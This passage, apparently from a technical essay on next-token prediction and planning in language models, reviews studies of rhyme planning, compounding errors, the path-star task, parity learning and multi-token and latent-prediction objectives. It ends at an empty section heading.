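Differences in loss don't reveal what a network is preparing. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a specific plan inside the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues used an auxiliary network to break Haiku's internal activity into features, patterns that a person can interpret. At the line break, before Haiku started the second line, they found features for "rabbit". When they suppressed these, Haiku more often chose other rhymes, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make Haiku end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word.

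The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, from a comparison that suits "rabbit" to a description that suits "habit". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require this for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and also shape the words before it (backward planning). Looking up "Paris" early is at most forward planning, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

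The Haiku study covers a few examples from one closed model. Haiku is a chat assistant, and developers normally train such assistants with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The study therefore shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not whether it learned to do so from next-token prediction.

Base models, which have only been through pretraining, provide a better test. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, covering base and instruction-tuned versions from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To steer a model toward a target rhyme, they averaged the hidden states at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the hidden state while the model processed a new line. Most models then used the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. By itself, this is weak evidence of planning.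 Changing the hidden state at the last word may simply have the same effect as ending the line in a different sound, and the model might not use that sound until it has to produce a rhyme.

In their other, more telling test, they took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Every model, including the base models, restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme, so the words in the middle of the line must have been leading toward it. Steering a model toward a different rhyme also produced lines that led toward the new one. Instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher, so later training seems to strengthen planning, but pretraining alone produces some of it.

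Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in five Qwen-3 models. They worked mainly with instruction-tuned versions, whose later training usually includes reinforcement learning or imitation of models that have had it. Their clearest evidence of planning came from the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the word that fits next is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. The base versions did slightly better on this task than the instruction-tuned ones, which suggests that pretraining is enough to teach it, although they traced the features only in the instruction-tuned models. On a similar task with "is" and "are", the base versions did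 clearly worse than the instruction-tuned ones.

In couplets, the Qwen models mostly started the second line without a plan. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line break caused the network to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Steering the larger models toward another rhyme changed the words leading up to it, but the changed words made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. This conflicts with what Maar and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place while the model chose its last word, so the new rhyme was available whatever words came before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to a plan that shows in the words themselves.

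*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) investigates where a model keeps the rhyme by training simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break. The classifiers were more accurate on larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the other 13 models almost never did. Most of those 13 switched only when they replaced the hidden state at the last word of the first line. So a classifier can find information in a network that the network doesn't use, which is a reason to discount claims of planning that rest on classifiers alone. The 63% is a rough figure because it comes from five pairs of prompts.

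Ma and Rui don't specify whether their models were base or instruction-tuned. However, Maar and colleagues could steer both versions of Gemma-3-27B at the line break, so this mechanism doesn't require reinforcement learning. The mechanism probably doesn't extend to all writing. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's classifiers were no better than a guess based on overall word frequencies at predicting the token eight places ahead.

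The evidence suggests that next-token prediction teaches models to prepare for later words, and that larger models do this more. But they do it mostly over short distances or where the text imposes a strong constraint, such as a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason planning is so limited. If a model fails to predict "an" in training, the software supplies it anyway, and the model can then easily predict "accountant". A model that trained on its own text would have to continue from its mistaken "a".

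### A guarantee for imperfect predictors

The chain rule guarantees good sequences only from a perfect predictor. Cao and Vempala prove a weaker guarantee for imperfect ones. In their setup, an observer is a program that receives the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model, and outputs 0 or 1. For instance, it might output 1 if a calculation contains an error. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's text and for the real text, averaged over all positions in a document. They show that minimising next-token loss can produce a model against which no observer up to a chosen size and running time has an advantage greater than a chosen ε.

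The proof turns any successful observer into a way of improving the model. If an observer has advantage α, one can lower the probability of each block of k tokens for which it would output 1, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, and that a slightly larger network can implement the change. So if the best network of the next size up improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, no observer with an advantage above ε can exist. Applying this test doesn't require building an observer or knowing what it would check for. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 per token.

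The loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of size increases can bring an improvement that large. If the starting size is picked at random from a wide enough range, trying two sizes is enough with probability at least 0.9. The required network size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the maximum size of the observer, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

The theorem relies on several assumptions that real training doesn't meet. It assumes that the model and the observer are both recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward, whereas most current models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which ordinary gradient methods don't guarantee, and that it minimises the loss over the true distribution of texts. Cao and Vempala leave open how much data that would take. The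 definition of advantage starts every test from a real document, so it covers the next k tokens after human text, but not what happens when a model has been continuing its own text for thousands of tokens.

The most serious limitation is running time. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that could write the sentence in any order would choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which is believed to be infeasible when the primes are large, although the answer is easy to check by multiplying. The theorem allows for such cases by letting the network's running time grow at least exponentially with k. A real language model does limited computation per token, so the guarantee doesn't extend to text that is much easier to check than to write.

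## Where one-step training falls short on long sequences

A language model can fail on a long sequence for several reasons, only some of which come from the one-step objective. Small errors may accumulate as it generates text. The network may be unable to match the source of its training text, or training may miss a solution that the network could represent. The model may also imitate its training text correctly, but good answers may be rare in that text. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to find the cause before lengthening the horizon. A first test compares the model's accuracy after true preceding text with its accuracy after text it wrote itself.

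### The compounding-error argument

If a model gets each token wrong with probability 0.001, its chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 5,000 tokens, the chance is below 1%. In general, the chance is (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate per token and n is the number of tokens. Nagarajan and Bachmann cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have made this argument against next-token prediction.

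The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the model never corrects an error. Independence often fails because some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose the error rate is 0.2% per token on half of all prompts and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of an error-free response rises to 57% because the model makes no errors on the easy half.

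Errors also cluster within a response. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reliability depends on a small number of tokens at which the model makes a consequential choice. By itself, this barely changes the chance of success at a given length. With twenty such tokens and a 5% risk of error at each, the chance is 36%. But the number of consequential choices may grow more slowly than the text, and if it stops growing, the risk of failure stops growing too. If a 2,000-token response contains 25 of these choices, the chance of success is 28%, whereas the simple formula gives 14%.

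Repair matters more, because a model that writes a wrong intermediate result may correct it a few lines later. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance that 1,000 tokens contain no lasting error is about 90%. Many departures from a reference text are also harmless, because another wording would have been just as good.

An error that stays in the context can make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which each step's failure probability equals a baseline plus a coefficient c times the sum of all earlier failure probabilities. The failure probability then grows by a factor of 1 + c per step. With a baseline of 1% and c = 0.05, it reaches 11% by step 50. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not estimate c from data. The effect makes recovery harder but does not change the chance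 of an error-free response, which depends only on steps with no earlier errors.

How far an error spreads depends partly on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) contrasts code, where it assumes most dependencies are local, with poetry, where one early error can spoil the whole poem. This contrast seems too simple, because a badly chosen data structure can break a program hundreds of lines later.

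Even where errors compound, the training objective may not be at fault. Nagarajan and Bachmann point out that the compounding-error argument assumes an accurate next-token predictor. With such a predictor, a program that checks each step and backtracks after an error might fix the problem.

### Imitation without a penalty for length

The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same as the task gets longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that under certain conditions the error rate falls fast enough to cancel the effect of length.

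They study a learner that imitates an expert from n complete demonstrations, each H steps long. Earlier analyses suggested that the learner's shortfall could grow with H², because one mistake could lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it would make further mistakes. Those analyses had the learner minimise the number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues analyse log loss instead, the loss that language models use, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

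$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is the average total reward, π* is the expert and π̂ is the learner. R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent. The length H does not appear in the bound. If the learner can represent a million policies, the maximum reward is 1 and δ = 0.01, then with 10,000 demonstrations its average reward is at most 0.015 below the expert's, whether a response has 100 tokens or 10,000. A real language model can represent vastly more policies, so the bound is far too loose to give useful numbers for one, but it shows that errors need not grow with length.

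The proof compares whole responses. In this version of the theorem, the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. The expert and the learner are in identical states until the learner first chooses a different action, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. Accuracy on the expert's text therefore carries over to the learner's own text. A response on which they differ lowers the reward by at most R. Log loss limits the chance of a difference because the token losses add up to the loss for the whole response.

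The theorem is consistent with the 37% figure, which is based on an error rate of 0.1% per token. But 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens contain ten times as many training tokens as 10,000 demonstrations of 100 tokens, and under the theorem's conditions, the learner's error per token falls enough to offset the greater length. The demonstrations must be as long as the task, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a model that trains on 100-token answers and then writes 1,000-token ones.

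The most important condition is that the learner's class contains the expert, meaning some setting of the parameters reproduces it exactly. Training must also find the policy in the class with the lowest log loss. The learner must use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, since otherwise log |Π| grows with H. Finally, the total reward must not grow with length. A single reward for the finished response meets this condition, but a reward of up to 1 at every step makes R equal to H, so the bound grows in proportion to length.

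Human text is not deterministic, and the guarantee is weaker when the expert is random. If the maximum reward is fixed, the bound on the shortfall still doesn't depend on sequence length, but it shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving it therefore takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², where H is the sequence length.

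Foster and colleagues also varied the episode length in experiments. As episodes got longer, the learner's shortfall stayed flat for a simulated walking robot and fell slightly for an Atari game. In text generation with transformers, it stayed largely flat, though the pattern was less clear.

### When the model cannot match the source

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the model class contains the expert. It constructs an example to show that minimizing log loss can then select the wrong model.

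Suppose that every text is 1,000 tokens long and that one text in a thousand takes an unusual form. Model A matches the source exactly on ordinary texts, but on unusual ones it gives the correct tokens far too little probability, which adds 2 to its loss per token. Its extra loss therefore averages 0.001 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 per text. Model B has a 0.15% chance of writing a wrong token at each position, whatever the text, so its extra loss is about 0.0015 per token, or 1.5 per text. B has the lower loss, so next-token training selects it over A. But A writes a good text 99.9% of the time, while B gets through 1,000 tokens without an error only 22% of the time. Both extra losses grow in proportion to text length, so training still selects B on longer texts, even though B's failures become more frequent and A's stay at one in a thousand.

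Rohatgi and colleagues measure this kind of loss with a factor C:

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^\star)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^\star)\;+\;\text{error from limited data}$$

D² is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole texts, which is zero when they are identical. If C were 1, training would do as well as the best model in the class, given enough data. For ordinary next-token training, C can grow in proportion to H, and it can be infinite if the models can assign near-zero probability to tokens that the source uses.

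Changing the loss can remove the infinite cases but not the growth with sequence length H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth remains for every method that fits the predictor for each position in turn, even with direct access to the source's true probabilities, so more data doesn't help.

The ρ-estimator avoids this growth, keeping C constant at any length. It compares models two at a time on the probabilities they give to whole texts, and it limits how much any single text can count. In the example, each unusual text counts at most 1 against A, while each ordinary text counts about 0.36 in its favour, so A wins easily. But the method is impractical for large networks because it has to search over pairs of models at once. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C close to constant even for a simple class of linear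 models, though growth as slow as √H remains possible. For such models with a two-token vocabulary, fitting blocks of K tokens as units reduces C to about H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

The proof that every next-token method loses a factor of H has limited practical relevance. It uses a class of models that, unlike transformers, share no parameters between positions. The best model in the class also has an error of only 2^−H, so for a text of H = 100 tokens, a hundred times that error is still negligible. The result for ordinary log loss is more relevant in practice, because the best model's error in that case can be large enough to matter once it grows with length.

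Which of the two theorems applies depends on whether the network can reproduce the source's probabilities closely enough, including on rare texts. A close match on average is not enough, as model A shows. No language model matches the probabilities of web text exactly, and a small model that imitates a much larger one may be far off. The match also fails when the source did work that the network can't do within a single token, as in the earlier prime-factor example. To check whether a poor match is causing the problem, a developer can train a larger network on the same data. If it is, the larger network should reduce the problem, but more data for the same network will not.

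### The path-star task

Both theorems assume that training finds the policy with the lowest loss. Nagarajan and Bachmann built a simple task where it doesn't, even though the network can represent the solution and has plenty of examples.

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms lead away from a central node. Suppose there are two arms, 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 → 6 and 7 → 5 → 2 → 8 → 1. The model receives the eight edges in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (6), and has to write the path 7, 3, 9, 4, 6. The only difficult step is the first, where the model must choose between 3 and 5. Tracing the edges backwards from the goal is easier than trying both arms, since only one edge leads into each node.

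Teacher forcing lets the model take a shortcut. When it has to predict 9, the training software has already supplied the 3, so the model only needs to find the edge that starts with 3. It can predict 4 and 6 the same way, without looking at the goal. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. A network learns the cheat quickly, and the later nodes then provide no further training signal.

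Only the first step still produces a useful loss. The network has to combine several backward lookups to predict that step, and learning only some of them doesn't lower the loss, because one wrong lookup usually makes the answer wrong. If it had ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, only one combination in 100,000 would lower the loss. Nagarajan and Bachmann argue that training then amounts to a blind search. The model ends up choosing an arm at random, so with d arms it is right about 1/d of the time.

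They trained GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model from 2019, on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph. The labels changed from example to example, so it could not memorise particular paths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs of the same shape:

| Graph | Standard training | First step only | Reversed path | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5-node paths | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
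| 2 arms, 20-node paths | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms, 5-node paths | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, 5-node paths | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms, 5-node paths | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Two further tests support this explanation. When Nagarajan and Bachmann started the model on a randomly chosen arm, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the arm led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 arms, where it had not learned to follow an arm. When they gave a smaller model the correct first step, it completed even 40-node paths with high accuracy. The errors therefore don't compound, and a model that backtracked after a failed check could at best try the arms one by one.

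In the "first step only" column, the model had no later nodes to predict, so it had no shortcut to learn, but it still performed at chance. The shortcut does harm by keeping the model from using the later nodes to learn the first step, and removing those nodes doesn't help either.

With reversal, the model writes the path from goal to start, so each node follows from the previous one by a single lookup and ordinary next-token training succeeds. But the designer must know which order makes the task easy. Training the model to write its working before the answer, in this case the backward path, has a similar effect, so the task is hard mainly for a model that must answer immediately.

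Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the true path in the input with dummy tokens, so the model must predict every node from the graph alone. The nodes nearest the goal are the easiest to find this way, and the model learned them first, then worked backwards. This is a form of predicting several tokens ahead, and it is fragile, as the two zeros in the table show. Only one of the smaller models that Nagarajan and Bachmann trained from scratch succeeded with it, and only on the simplest graph, although the same models could solve most of the graphs in reverse.

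### Later work on path-star graphs

Later papers largely accept that next-token training fails on this task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) stresses that even a small graph is enough to cause the failure, and notes that teacherless training did not work consistently. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation, since the backward solution is simple and transformers can learn it from a slightly different objective.

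Several changes to what the model predicts solve the task, but their results do not fully agree. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every graph shape tested when the model also learns to predict its own next hidden state. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several objectives on eight-layer transformers. On graphs with five arms and paths of length five, only predicting the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy, and predicting four tokens at once failed.

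*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a more favourable account of predicting two tokens at once. In a two-layer network trained on very small graphs, this objective produced a mechanism that works backwards from the goal. An eight-layer network showed the same attention patterns on graphs with five paths of five nodes. Since the other study used graphs and networks of similar size, whether multi-token prediction succeeds probably depends on details of the training set-up.

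All these experiments use an artificial task, and it is unclear how much ordinary text resembles it. Nagarajan and Bachmann conjecture that a model trained on novels would fail to plan plot twists for the same reason, because the text of the twist makes the resolution easy to predict. They did not test this or try models larger than GPT-2 Large. The evidence that base models plan rhymes counts against a general inability to plan. The difference may be that a rough guess at a rhyme improves the prediction of nearby words, whereas a partly correct solution on a path-star graph does not improve prediction.

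### Parity with rare long demonstrations

Next-token prediction can also fail when the model has learned a good method, because the model uses the method only as often as it appears in the training text. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this with parity, the product of a list of bits that are each +1 or −1. For the list −1, +1, −1, −1, a short answer gives only the result, −1. A long answer gives the running product after each bit (−1, −1, +1, −1), ending with the result.

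The parity of a string of ±1 bits, which is their product, is very hard to learn from short answers that give only the final result. Flipping any one bit flips the result, so seeing only some of the bits doesn't help a network predict it, and the network must use all of them in a single step. A long answer that writes out the intermediate products is easier to learn from, because each step needs only the previous product and the next bit.

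Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to 50 bits, using mixtures of the two kinds of answer. When 25% of the training answers were long, the models were still at chance after nearly 13 million examples under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. But when the researchers sampled from the models' probabilities, 25% of the answers were long and correct. The rest were short guesses, half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. The models had learned the long method and used it as often as it appeared in the training data.

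Greedy decoding hides this skill because it stops after the first token. A long answer always begins with the first bit, and a short one matches the first bit by chance half the time. So 62.5% of the training answers begin with the first bit (25% long and 37.5% short). After that token, stopping is more likely than continuing, by 60% to 40%, so the model gives the first bit as its answer. Continuing becomes more likely when the share of long answers, p, exceeds (1 − p)/2, which happens above p = 1/3. The transformers' accuracy rose sharply near this threshold.

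Next-token training scores the decision to stop by how often the training texts stop there, while reinforcement learning scores it by whether the answer is correct, up to 50 tokens later. If each round trains the model only on its own correct answers, all the long answers remain but only half the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double. A 25% share of long answers rises to 40% in one round, and greedy decoding then solves the task. Starting from 5%, this takes four rounds. For a simplified linear model with a reward for fully correct working, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the initial share of long answers. The procedure stays efficient provided that long answers are not exponentially rare in the number of bits.

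The transformer experiments followed this pattern with several reinforcement-learning methods, in most cases even when the reward checked only the final answer. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started too early, because the model had not yet learned the long method. Multiplication showed the same pattern. When worked examples made up 25% of the data, models went from near zero to high accuracy on five-digit numbers once reinforcement learning began. With seven-digit numbers and 10% worked examples, models never learned the written method from next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning could not make up for that.

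Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on the reasoning for every problem. With reinforcement learning, the model quickly closed the gap and then went further, producing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, probably by drawing on its pretraining.

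In the parity task, the model already used the method, though rarely, and reinforcement learning made it common. Prediction alone worked well when long demonstrations made up 75% of the data, so a developer who could pick them out could get much the same result by training mainly on those. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of needing only a way to check answers.

### Testing for the cause

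On a task with checkable answers, a developer can separate these causes with a few tests. One test measures the model's accuracy at each position, given the true preceding text. If accuracy is high at every position but the model's own responses still fail, errors are compounding during generation, and checking and resampling may be enough. If the gap shrinks when a larger network is trained on the same data, the smaller one probably could not match the source.

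If accuracy is low at particular positions, the developer can next supply the correct tokens there and let the model continue. If the model then succeeds, this suggests a pattern like the path-star task, where a few early choices depend on later ones. The developer can then retrain the same network on the same examples with the tokens reordered or the true answer hidden from the input. A large improvement means the one-step objective caused the failure. Without one, the test is inconclusive, because hiding the answer can make a task too hard for a small network to learn.

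The remaining test compares the model's greedy answers with many sampled ones. If the model regularly samples correct answers but its greedy answer is wrong, rewarding whole responses is likely to help. If it almost never samples a correct answer, a reward has little to reinforce, and the developer should first improve the demonstrations or change what the model predicts.

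## Predicting further ahead without reinforcement learning

The smallest change to next-token training is to have the model predict more of what follows, while keeping the corpus and the supervised loss. This makes some models better at coding and can speed up generation. But the horizon stays at zero, because the model's predictions still don't affect the text it trains on.

### Multi-token prediction

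Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens from every position in a text. The loss adds up the cross-entropy for all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_n=-\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

With n = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. With n = 3, a model that has read only "Ice" must predict "melts", "when" and "heated", each at its correct position.

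The n predictions share most of the network, which computes one hidden state per position. Each of the n future tokens has its own output head, made of transformer layers, which turns that state into a prediction. Gloeckle and colleagues removed one shared layer for each head they added, so the models they compared had the same number of parameters. Each head produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Storing these for all heads at once would take a lot of memory, so they processed the heads one after another during training.

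They trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. Multi-token prediction made the small models worse and the large ones better. At 13 billion parameters, it solved 12% more problems than next-token training on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems that their 7-billion-parameter models solved in one attempt, including on the introductory part of APPS, a harder collection:

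| Training tokens | Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 billion | 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 200 billion | 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 200 billion | 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 trillion (4 passes) | 1 | 40.7 | 31.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 trillion (4 passes) | 4 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 4.3 |

Predicting four tokens worked best on MBPP and HumanEval, but after four passes through the data its lead on HumanEval disappeared, except when the models had 100 attempts per problem, where it still led by about three points. The results on ordinary language were weaker. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered scores slightly. On grade-school mathematics, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion training tokens but behind after 500 billion. The evidence for better quality therefore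 comes mainly from code.

### The sequential version and faster generation

DeepSeek changed the design for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an extra module that combines the hidden state at one position with the true next token to predict the token after that. Additional modules can each predict one token further ahead. Training averages the modules' losses, multiplies the average by a weight and adds it to the ordinary next-token loss.

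The modules can also speed up generation through speculative decoding. An extra module uses little compute to draft a token beyond the next one, and the main model checks the draft in a single pass, keeping it only if it is consistent with the main model's predictions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main model accepts 80% to 90% of the drafted second tokens. Each pass yields 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average, which is consistent with the reported 1.8-fold increase in generation speed.

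Several other developers have adopted the design, including those of MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next (*Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026). Speed alone could justify that choice, so it does not show that the objective makes models better. DeepSeek claims the design improves both speed and quality, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the company's comparison ignores the extra time needed to train the modules. Given the same total training time, the baseline could have trained on more text.

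Faster generation is also weak evidence that training taught the model to look ahead. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that ordinary next-token models already hold a lot of information about later tokens, and extracts it with small additions during fine-tuning. However, Gloeckle and colleagues found that extra heads were much more accurate when they were part of pretraining than when they were added afterwards.

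### Several one-step problems

Each extra head is trained on another one-step problem, with the same implicit reward as in next-token training but for a token further ahead. Its prefix comes from the corpus, and its prediction never becomes part of a later prefix. In DeepSeek's version, the training software supplies the true intermediate token, which is also teacher forcing. Papers on these methods often call the prediction distance a "horizon", but no token's score includes a later reward.

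The objective changes what the network has to compute, because an extra head makes preparing for later tokens part of each position's own task. The head must also predict a later token without seeing the tokens in between, which can remove shortcuts such as the one in the path-star task.

Separate heads have a weakness of their own. Suppose the corpus continues "They moved to" with "San Francisco" 40% of the time, "New York" 30% and "New Orleans" 30%. The first head learns to give "New" 60% and "San" 40%. The second learns to give "Francisco" 40% and the other two words 30% each. Both heads are perfectly calibrated, but if one samples a token from each, the result is:

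| Pair | Share of the corpus | Share when sampling from separate heads |
|---|---|---|
| New Francisco | 0% | 24% |
| New York | 30% | 18% |
| New Orleans | 30% | 18% |
| San Francisco | 40% | 16% |
| San York | 0% | 12% |
| San Orleans | 0% | 12% |

The most probable pair of tokens names a city that doesn't exist. More training wouldn't help, because each head already has the lowest loss it can reach. DeepSeek's module avoids the problem because it receives "New" and can split its probability between "York" and "Orleans". The problem does little harm during generation, because the software either uses only the first head or checks every draft. But it means the loss doesn't directly train the network to represent which tokens belong together.

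### The belief-state transformer

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) makes this point precise. It defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far from which one could generate every possible continuation with the correct probability. Its counterexample has four equally common sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, so the last two letters match after D and differ after S. After either first letter, the heads that predict the second and third letters should each give A and B a probability of 50%. The model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss even if its final hidden state at the first letter doesn't record whether that letter was D or S. The network can look the letter up through attention when it needs it later.

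This proves that training does not guarantee a belief state, but networks may still form one. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that ordinary next-token transformers often do, though on one task the belief state could be recovered only by combining several layers. These transformers may still lack a compact belief state in the final layer, where the model makes its prediction.

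The belief-state transformer of Hu and colleagues adds a second network that reads backwards from the end of the text. Each training example uses a prefix and a later suffix, with a gap between them. The model predicts the first and last tokens of the gap from the hidden states of the prefix and suffix. The gap can have any length, so the prediction distance extends to the end of the text. At the optimum, the prefix state must be a belief state, because one could use it to generate the whole continuation backwards, from the last token to the first. For normal generation, the suffix is empty and the backward network needs no further computation.

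They trained an 80-million-parameter version on simple children's stories and had it write the text between a given beginning and ending. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its stories to the baseline's 64% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 74%). The baseline was an 85-million-parameter transformer trained to fill in missing text with a similar amount of computation. The backward network is well suited to this task, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary writing.

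The method also takes a lot of compute, because a text of T tokens has about T²/2 prefix-suffix pairs. The original version trained about fifteen times more slowly than a standard transformer and predicted the next token less well (a loss of 1.013 against 0.929). A later version uses one network for both directions and samples 2% of the pairs. It matches the standard loss, at 0.926, but still trains nearly four times more slowly.

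### Predicting hidden states

Next-latent prediction, where "latent" means a hidden state, is meant to produce the same kind of summary with less computation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a small auxiliary network takes the current final-layer hidden state and the true next token, and predicts the hidden state at the next position. Penalising its error trains the main network to produce hidden states that can be predicted this way. Training treats the target hidden state as fixed, so that the network doesn't simply make all its hidden states alike.

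In theory, it is enough to train the auxiliary network to predict the hidden state one step ahead. If a hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token, and the state and that token together determine the next hidden state, these two operations can be repeated to the end of the text. In the DAA example, the state after D must differ from the state after S. Otherwise the auxiliary network would receive the same input when "A" follows either one, and could not output a state that predicts A in one case and B in the other. Training can also run the auxiliary network for several steps to provide more feedback.

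The researchers pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They also trained separate models on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target. With 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, one solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first multiplication makes sense only in view of the final division. Multi-token and next-latent training look one extra step ahead in this comparison:

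| Training | Perplexity on web text | Average of 8 benchmarks | Countdown accuracy | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 10.52 | 58.82 | 33.1 | 3.09 |
| Multi-token | 10.90 | 58.73 | 39.2 | 2.80 |
| Next-latent | 10.83 | 58.79 | 54.8 | 3.09 |
| Belief-state transformer | not trained | not trained | 42.3 | 0.89 |

Next-latent prediction helped much less on the language benchmarks than on Countdown. With two steps, it raised the benchmark average to 59.21, only 0.4 points above the baseline, and the gain was not consistent across benchmarks. Both extra objectives also raised perplexity, meaning they made next-token prediction slightly worse. On Countdown, next-latent prediction lost most of its advantage over multi-token prediction when both used eight extra steps, scoring 58.7 against 57.3.

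Errors can build up when the auxiliary network predicts many steps in a row. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level to reduce this. An attention module summarises the last few hidden states, and another network predicts what that summary will be a full window later, without seeing the tokens in between. A second next-token head also uses the summary. The additions are used only in training, so generation works as in a standard model.

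Shi and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On HumanEval, next-token training scored 8.77%, multi-token prediction 9.21%, next-latent prediction 10.58% and the hierarchical method 11.33%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so adding the second level solved about one more problem than next-latent prediction and about four more than next-token training. They report only one score per method, so chance is hard to rule out. The hierarchical model did predict hidden states more accurately at longer distances, up to eight steps ahead. This paper, the next-latent paper and the belief-state paper share several authors at Microsoft Research, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

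### Predicting a summary of the future

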